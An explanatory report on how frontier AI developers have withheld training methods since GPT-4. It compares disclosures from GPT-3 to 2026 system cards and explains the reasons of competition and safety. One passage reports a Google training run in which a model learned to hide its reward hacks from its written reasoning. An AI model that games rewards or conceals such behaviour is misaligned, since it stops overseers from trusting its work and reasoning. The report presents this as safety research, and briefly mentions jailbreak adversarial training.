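# Declining disclosure of frontier AI training methods and what outsiders can infer about unpublished work

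## Training reports, unpublished work and why the difference matters

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Until about 2022, they usually published papers on how they had built their largest models. In March 2023, OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that left out nearly everything about how it built the model. Since then, most frontier developers have withheld the architecture, the data, the amount of computation and the training method.

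A few developers publish nearly everything about how they train their models, many publish a partial account, and some information gets out through lawsuits, job advertisements and former employees. Outsiders don't know how closely the work they can see resembles the rest. Knowing what a full account of a model would have to contain makes it easier to see what is missing.

### The stages of building a model

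The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, gave an unusually full account of its work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It released six models, 380 checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The team compares its largest model mainly with other open models, so its published methods show what kinds of work go into a model but are a weaker guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic do that work.

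The team first gathered web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and generated about 10 trillion further tokens of synthetic text. To repeat this step, a reader would need to know which documents the developer used, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and point out that naming "Common Crawl", a public archive of web pages, does not show which pages a developer selected or what it did to them.

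Some models are trained on the outputs of another model, a method called distillation, which can take very little compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so a reader who did not know about BERT would underestimate the compute needed to reproduce the result.

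In pre-training the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection, 15.1 trillion tokens in the case of the K2 Team's largest model. This stage uses most of the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so developers settle its main choices beforehand in small trials and extrapolate. For this they rely on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. A common form is

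L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C the training compute, L₀ the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants that the developer estimates from small runs. If b were 0.1, doubling the compute would remove about 7% of the error above L₀.

The settings of the final run come from a chain of experiments, and someone who wanted to repeat the reasoning as well as the run would need those experiments too. The K2 Team, for example, chose its data mix using the test scores it predicted at full scale rather than the scores it measured in small trials, and used more web text as a result. Scale can also change how methods compare. Epoch AI describes a study that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same error, and at 3×10¹⁶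 FLOP, 26 times less. An outsider who tests a method with little compute may therefore reject something that would work well at the scale frontier developers use.

The architecture is also part of the recipe. In a mixture of experts, each input activates only some of the parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token, roughly 6%. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion and uses 2.8 billion, or 17.5%. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to what it costs to run.

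Many developers now add a phase called mid-training, which uses more specialised data, between pre-training and post-training. In *K2-Horizon*, this phase used about 1.9 trillion tokens and extended the text the model can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition. As a result, "pre-training" may not cover the same work in two different reports.

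Post-training turns a text predictor into something people can use. Developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training favours whatever scored well. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching checkable answers after writing out intermediate steps. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest model this way, including one for web search and one for scientific reasoning. It then merged their parameters, which took a few minutes, and closed the remaining gaps with demonstrations. The whole process took 13.3 days. Anyone repeating it would need the practice environments, the scoring rules and the order of the steps.

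Developers evaluate models at every stage. A test score means little unless the reader knows the version of the test, the prompts, the number of attempts, the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back) and whether any test questions were in the training data. None of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the audit's criterion on this last point, though some developers had reported checks for selected tests.

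Serving means running the finished model for its users. Developers make it cheaper with methods such as quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision. The K2 Team also built an add-on that speeds up text generation by up to 2.2 times. Anyone trying to match a commercial service would need these details, the hardware, and the standing instructions the company places before each user's message.

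### What each kind of release lets an outsider do

A technical report is a developer's own description of a model, usually not peer reviewed. It tells outsiders only what the developer chose to include, which is often an outline. All 41 entries that Islam and Zaman checked named the model's training stages, and 37 gave the size of the data. Only two reported the compute used for the final training run in enough detail to earn credit.

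A system card is a developer's document on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and it may contain very little about training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages, but its section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has only one section on data and training, among many on capabilities and safeguards. An outsider can use a system card to compare safety results between models and dispute the company's judgement of the risks, but cannot begin to rebuild the model from it.

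A peer-reviewed paper has at least had readers who did not work on it, but reviewers' judgments vary and their checks can be incomplete. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that they need not verify every line. Outsiders therefore get a method described well enough to satisfy a few reviewers, but they still have to find out whether it works.

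Released weights let outsiders do much more. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and training code are public, and then run it, retrain it for new purposes and inspect its architecture. They can do none of this with a closed model, which they can use only through the developer's service. But weights provide much less information than a full description of the training method. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect training methods from theft, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to apply it. They add that some of the methods can be worked out from the weights. The data is harder to recover. None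 of the 27 open-weight entries in Islam and Zaman's audit came with training code or enough information to reassemble the data, though this is partly a matter of definition, because the audit grouped models by what their developers had released.

Released code and data come closest to letting an outsider repeat the work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) accompanied a release of models, the full training and evaluation code, and every training dataset. With such a release and enough computing power, an outsider can rerun the training, or start from a checkpoint halfway through and change one thing to see its effect. Releases of this kind can still have gaps. For the later stages of training, the K2 Team published the programs that generate its data but not all of the data.

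### Techniques, tasks and results

What a developer keeps to itself may be a technique, a task or a result, and outsiders lose something different in each case.

A technique is a method that works, such as a data filter or a rule for scoring answers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, anyone could see that the model worked through a problem before answering, but OpenAI did not publish the training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, unlike a subtle training trick that leaves no visible signature. There may be many such tricks, and nobody outside can list them. Publication lag is the time between a company's first use of a technique and a public description good enough to reproduce it, so the release of o1 did not end the lag for its training method.

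The capability gap, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on tests, is easier to observe. It is not a reliable measure of how long methods stay secret, because an open-weight developer can know a method but lack the compute to use it.

Tasks are the pieces of work that people or AI agents do in the course of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI agents increasingly do some of these tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, so outsiders know that the task took place but little about what it involved. Tasks can go unreported even when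 the techniques are public. For example, the K2 Team's timeline of its training runs leaves out the time between stages, when the team was preparing data, running trials and waiting for machines.

The results of training work include its failures. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the compute cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trials. Outsiders do not know what most of those trials found. Outside analysts have estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, but that hardware served many projects, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The K2 Team did publish one of its failures. When it applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, a problem known as entropy collapse, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead. A rival who reads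 this can skip the failed attempt. Failures are probably the hardest withheld information for outsiders to reconstruct, because no finished model contains them.

Withheld methods can save a great deal of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is around tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In its newsletter, Epoch also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms, though it isn't sure the numbers add up. According to the K2 Team, open releases disclose the pipelines that produce training data less often than any other part of model development. If Epoch and the K2 Team are both right, most of the gain comes from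 the work that developers disclose least.

### Public work as a sample of private work

The task population is every piece of work that people and AI agents at frontier developers do to build models, published or not. The visible sample is the part outsiders can see through papers, code, reports or other records. Selection bias is the error of treating a non-random visible sample as representative of the population.

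METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered selection bias in an experiment it began in August 2025 on how AI tools affect software developers' speed. Participants had to do some of their work without AI, and more and more developers refused to take part for that reason. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that their estimate of the speed-up was probably too low, presumably because the developers who refused were those AI helped most. Published work from frontier developers is also a selected sample, because the companies decide most of what outsiders see and have commercial reasons to leave out their most valuable work.

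The difference between published and unpublished work matters for measuring whether AI can do AI research, because the tests come mostly from public work. For *FrontierCS 2* (2026), the FrontierCS Team took published papers with their code, deleted each paper's main contribution, and asked AI agents to do at least as well as the missing part. The 20 machine-learning tasks in AIRS-Bench, a benchmark used in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), also come from published papers. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that were not yet public, to avoid the risk that agents had already seen the answers, but both were conference submissions and so were also meant for publication. A good score on such tests shows that an agent can redo the sort of research that gets published. It is less clear what the score shows about unpublished research. That work may be harder, since Chan and colleagues note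 that real research has vaguer goals, longer timescales and more coordination than the tests capture. It may also be easier, if much of it is routine engineering not worth writing up. Evaluators who see a company's internal work may not be able to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

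## How the technical reports lost their detail, from GPT-3 to 2026

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, it published a long paper containing most of what a rival would have needed to plan a similar training run.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind published before GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the dimensions of all eight models trained for the study, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, has 96 layers and passes 12,288 numbers per token from one layer to the next. The paper also gives the batch size (the number of tokens processed between parameter updates) and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

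Brown and colleagues were just as specific about the data. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, favouring pages that resembled good reference texts. The filtered pages made up 60% of the training mix, with another 22% from a second collection of web pages, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from Wikipedia. Because they sampled the better sources more often, training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. They also disclosed that a bug had caused their filter to miss some test questions in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much.

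For the training compute they showed their working. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation leaves out the attention step, which usually adds less than 10%. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third, so a developer that wants to hide one has to hide at least one other.

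OpenAI explained GPT-3's method fairly openly, but even then it described the two book collections only as internet-based and did not release the training data or the weights. GPT-3 had no post-training to describe, because the team deliberately left it as a text predictor.

In March 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published something more useful to a competitor than the specifications of one model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, and one of their three methods was to fit this curve to the results:

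L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is again the prediction error, and E is the part of it that cannot be removed. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little training. The team estimated the constants A, B, α and β from its runs. Earlier research involving OpenAI had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of training tokens should each grow by about 3.2 times.

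Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule on a large model. DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute budget of about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. DeepMind published Chinchilla's dimensions, its hardware and the share of each source in its training text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at full scale, so the rule relied heavily on extrapolation. Even so, any developer with a model like GPT-3 could conclude from the paper that it had been training on far too little text and could get better results with the computers it already had.

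### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method. The next section examines the reasons it cited, competition and safety. Because the report omitted the parameter count, token count and compute, outsiders could not use the formula above to calculate any of them.

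OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer, that it had pre-trained the model on public data and data licensed from other companies, and that it had then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers supply the score. It also reported that RLHF made little difference to the exam results, and that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after it.

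The most technical passage in the GPT-4 report is about forecasting. OpenAI fitted a scaling law, of the kind described in the previous section, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, it used the curve and accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. A similar forecast for a programming test, based on models with at most a thousandth of the compute, was also accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI's graph of the results shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much any of the models used. OpenAI also measured the error on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have. Rivals learned that such forecasts were possible, but they would have had to develop the method themselves.

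The GPT-4 Technical Report gives a few facts about the training data in its notes to the test scores. OpenAI had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pre-training data. Portions of another test, BIG-bench, had got in by accident, and OpenAI dropped that test from its results. GPT-4 had also seen a minority of the exam questions during training, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score. OpenAI disclosed these details because it had to defend its test results, but the report otherwise omits how it built the dataset.

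### Google, Anthropic and Meta after GPT-4

Google's report on PaLM 2 came out two months after GPT-4's. In 2022 Google had disclosed that the first PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. For PaLM 2 it withheld the size and the details of the architecture, saying only that the largest model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and had used more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so PaLM 2 presumably trained on more than 780 billion tokens, but the report gives no way to tell how many more.

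The first Gemini report, in December 2023, was similar. Google gave parameter counts only for the two smallest models, which it had designed to run on phones. It said more about hardware. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, Google trained the largest model, Ultra, on a "large fleet" of TPUv4 chips, its own AI processors, and the middle model, Pro, in a matter of weeks with a fraction of Ultra's resources. The publication suggested that Google used the older chip for Ultra because it did not yet have enough of the newer TPUv5e, which offered 2.3 times the price-performance for training language models. Outsiders could have calculated Ultra's training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, but Google disclosed neither.

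In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic described the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, non-public data from other companies, data from paid contractors and data it had generated itself. It named Amazon and Google as suppliers of the computing hardware and said it used human feedback and a written set of principles in post-training, but it gave no parameter count.

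Meta had published a long paper on Llama 3 (discussed in a later section), but for Llama 4, released in April 2025, it published a blog post and a model card but no technical report. Outsiders could still learn more from these than from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so Meta could hardly have hidden its size. The smaller released version, Scout, has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Meta also said that it had trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, using 5 million hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips. With the active parameters as N, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 13 times the compute of GPT-3. Meta did not explain how it had filtered the text, what it had tried in small trials or what had failed.

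Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025, but Google (2025) published a card for the preview version only in April. The card listed deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering as data processing steps, without quantities. On hardware, Google named its TPUs and explained that such chips suit the large computations of AI training and are much faster than ordinary processors. A longer report in June added that the Gemini 2.5 models were mixtures of experts. The hardware passage in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, is almost word for word the same as the one in the Gemini 2.5 card, so readers learn very little about either generation from it.

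### The 2026 documents

OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026. The card describes training in roughly 110 words, about 0.3% of its text. Only the first sentence is specifically about Astra, and even that includes the phrase "Like OpenAI's other models". In it, OpenAI says it trained Astra on diverse datasets and passed the data through a processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information. The rest describes in general terms how OpenAI's models learn through reasoning training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI listed six updates to the card that month, including alignment tests, a corrected medical score and newly added models, but none expanded the account of training.

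OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form for the European Union, gives more information about the data. The form offers three size bands for text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. The K2 Team's largest model, with 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, would fall in the same band. OpenAI also ticked the top bands for images (more than a billion) and for audio and video (more than a million hours each).

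The form asks for the names of large public datasets, and OpenAI named one, Common Crawl. For GPT-3 it had given the number of Common Crawl tokens, their share of the training mix and the filtering method. The form also asks for the most relevant domain names that OpenAI's crawler visited, but OpenAI listed only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. Asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements for data, it ticked "other" rather than yes or no, and explained that it has broad partnerships that may include access to non-public content.

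Other answers are more informative. According to OpenAI, Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. It learned partly from synthetic data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models, some from other companies, which is a form of distillation. OpenAI also used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex where users' settings allowed it, and commissioned professionals to create examples of real office work.

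In the form, OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for any training data, four weeks before the release, but its web crawling stopped in May. Any later data must therefore have come from elsewhere, and much of it was probably for post-training. The crawl period begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so it can't refer only to pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected. OpenAI doesn't explain the early start date.

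OpenAI disclosed one fact about hardware in its launch publicity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* relays the company's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. To calculate the training compute, an outsider would also need each chip's speed, the share of that speed the run achieved and the run's length.

Anthropic again described the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The wording has changed little since Claude 3. Anthropic did disclose that the two models share the same weights and differ in their safeguards. Fable has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to approved partners. Anthropic's *System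 Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, from September, describes the same arrangement. A difference in scores between Fable and Mythos therefore comes from the safeguards, not from a different training method.

The table lists what the developers disclosed about each model in the documents and announcements above. "Withheld" means they gave no figure or description.

| Model | Parameters | Architecture | Training data | Training compute | Hardware | Post-training |
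|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | All main dimensions | 300 billion tokens; five sources with shares | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Nvidia V100 GPUs | None |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | All main dimensions | 1.4 trillion tokens; sources with shares | About 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | TPUv3 and TPUv4 | None |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Transformer | Public and licensed data | Withheld | Withheld | RLHF |
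| PaLM 2 (2023) | Fewer than PaLM | Transformer | Types of source | More than PaLM | TPUv4 | Instruction tuning in some versions |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Smallest models only | Transformer | Types of source | Withheld | TPUv4 and TPUv5e | Demonstrations and RLHF |
| Claude 3 (2024) | Withheld | Withheld | Types of source | Withheld | Amazon and Google cloud | Human feedback and written principles |
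| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 109 billion, 17 billion active | Mixture of experts | About 40 trillion tokens; types of source | 5 million chip-hours | Nvidia H100 GPUs | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Withheld | Mixture of experts | Types of source and filter | Withheld | TPUs | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Withheld | Withheld | Over 10 trillion text tokens; types of source | Withheld | Over 100,000 GPUs | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |

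The decline is steepest for parameters and compute. Developers of closed models still describe their data, but mostly by type of source. The last column is harder to compare over time because GPT-3 and Chinchilla had no post-training to disclose. Companies now withhold details of some work that hardly existed in 2020, such as reasoning training, so the table probably understates how much has gone missing. A reader of the GPT-3 paper could follow nearly the whole training process, whereas a large part of the work on a current model is described only as "reinforcement learning for reasoning".

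### Longer documents, mostly about safety

The documents have grown, but their descriptions of training have shrunk. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's architecture, data and training in about three pages, with about four more in the appendices, and its broader impacts in about five. Willison (2026) noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. The card's table of contents lists both the section on training data and process and the next section, on crowd workers, as starting on page 12, so the training section is less than a page long.

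The "Model Training" section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins on page 8, and the next section begins on page 9. Google placed it in a chapter on safety and security mitigations, alongside sections on monitoring and suspending accounts. The assessments of misuse risks, loss of control and alignment begin on pages 21, 63 and 90. Google devotes about five pages to whether AI is speeding up its own AI research, far more than it gives to how it trained the model.

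Longer system cards give outsiders safety results that were almost entirely unavailable in 2020, but they don't make up for the research papers that have disappeared. Comparing the two is open to the fair objection that nobody should expect a training recipe in a system card. However, OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card together with a technical report, though a thin one, and by 2026 a new closed model often came with only a safety document.

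### Training details in safety disclosures

The safety document is now often the longest one, so new facts about training tend to appear there. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment through changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". So OpenAI now chooses some of its pre-training data with the model's later behaviour in mind. It also built its protections for teenagers into post-training, and trained the model to become more cautious with users flagged as high-risk.

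The section on attacks is more specific. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which tries to trick them into following malicious instructions. To check whether the defence works on unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training. OpenAI outlines the method but doesn't say how much compute it takes or how it balances this training against the rest.

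According to Willison, Anthropic says in the Fable 5 card that it limits Claude's usefulness for requests about frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines or the infrastructure for training across many machines. The company explains that recent models can speed up their own development. The restriction suggests that Anthropic thinks its model could help with the work it keeps private, though it doesn't reveal a method.

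The fullest example is Google's account of a training mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes scores well without doing the task as its developers intended, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. One remedy is to penalize hacks, but if the penalty also applies to the model's written reasoning, a known danger is that the model may learn to stop mentioning its hacks, which is easier than to stop hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which Google had accidentally applied such a penalty to the reasoning.

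Google's safety report on the model gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a good guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change.

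This is useful but limited evidence about the danger. Google says the run was small and not part of any production model, and the explanation rests on a comparison between two runs. Google uses the example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The disclosure is also a rare look at an ordinary accident inside a frontier developer. Outsiders learn from it that Google's training has included a penalty for hacks, that the reasoning was exposed to this penalty in at least one run, and that Google can track the words in the reasoning separately from the features of the solutions. They don't learn what the tasks were, how Google identified hacks, how large the model was or how long the mistake went unnoticed. Google probably published this failure because it supports a safety policy the company wants to defend. A failed attempt to improve the model's mathematics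 would not obviously belong in a safety report.

Outsiders can also try to connect such facts with what they observe, but it is easy to infer too much. Cheng compared Google's figures with a separate test of how well models can control what their written reasoning shows, on which Gemini models, even the weaker ones, do better than OpenAI's. Google's accounts of how it trained the models it sells are too brief to confirm or rule out that it put similar pressure on their reasoning, and the run it described was not part of any of them.

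## Why developers withhold training methods, and what the law requires

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving so much out of the GPT-4 report. Critics and lawyers have also suggested the risk of copyright suits and the weak protection that patents give to algorithms. All four reasons would lead a company to publish less, but they don't all explain the same omissions. For instance, fear of copyright suits would explain hiding the training data but not the number of parameters.

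### Competition

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason for withholding details of GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, quotes him as saying "it is simply a competitive environment" and reports that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. Sutskever said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. OpenAI's staff described their methods in general terms but would not give quantities such as the model's size and the number of chips. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, told Kahn that OpenAI had spent about six months after pre-training making the model safer and easier to use, and that it had trained GPT-4 on simulated conversations written by GPT-4 itself so that it would make fewer things up.

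Google's history is the best evidence that rivals can profit from a published method. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. After ChatGPT took Google by surprise, the company declared a "code red" and reorganised itself to catch up. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a researcher at Google DeepMind could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

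Critics usually reply that the whole field slows down when its leading laboratories stop sharing. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, makes this argument in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Abildgaard doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its protein structure prediction system, as readily. AlphaFold is a weak example, because DeepMind's new restrictions mainly concerned generative AI. But even if Abildgaard is right about the field, Google still gains by withholding a method while its rivals publish theirs, and so does each rival. The argument therefore gives no single company a reason to publish unless secrecy also harms that company. The most likely harm is to recruitment, since researchers build their careers on papers.

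### How Google DeepMind controls publication

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported on how Google DeepMind decides what its researchers may publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web.

DeepMind researchers need several approvals before they can publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report. Generative AI papers that DeepMind considers "strategic" have to wait six months, and some other papers never come out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists the kinds of content that can stop a paper, including sensitive information about the Gemini models and comparisons in which Gemini does badly. Withholding those comparisons protects Gemini's reputation rather than its design. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to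 avoid appearing hostile.

Some researchers objected, and a few left because of the rules. One told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer for a researcher". DeepMind acknowledged that it had changed its policy, and said that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Nobody outside the company knows how many papers it has delayed or blocked.

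A six-month delay in publication can be worth a lot of money. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the figure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a company whose methods were six months out of date would need 2^(6/8), or about 1.7 times, as much compute as a company with current ones. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, it would need 3.2 times as much. On a training run that would cost $100 million with current methods, the extra compute would cost $70 million to $220 million. An embargo on some of one company's papers would preserve only part of this advantage, because rivals do their own research.

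Some evidence suggests that restricting publication may hurt recruitment. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

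The rules are probably not the main cause of the departures. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, and low morale. Anthropic has also long kept its research on model capabilities private, yet Zeki counted 22 arrivals there for each departure in 2025. A young company growing so fast would have a high ratio anyway, but the figure suggests that secrecy alone does not drive researchers away. It may matter more that DeepMind changed the terms for people who had joined to do open research. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

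Nolan reports no relaxation of the rules since then. In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the division to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

### Publication reviews at Meta and OpenAI

In 2025, The Information reported that Meta would require FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, to put its work through an additional check before publication. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. Two people familiar with the matter described the new rule, and six said that some members of the laboratory saw it as a loss of freedom. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, talked to colleagues about possibly resigning as its chief scientist.

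A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had stopped anyone from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both accounts may be true, because an extra review can delay or discourage a paper without forbidding it.

The known disputes at OpenAI concern research on policy and economics. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained of similar difficulties when he left in October 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also berated a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that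 implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world must also take responsibility for the outcomes. Although none of these disputes involved training methods, they suggest that OpenAI, like DeepMind, may sometimes hold research back to protect its reputation.

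### Safety and misuse

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The passage does not mention competition, the reason Sutskever put first five years later.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had described the model's architecture in a paper from the start, and its worry then was mostly about people using the finished model.

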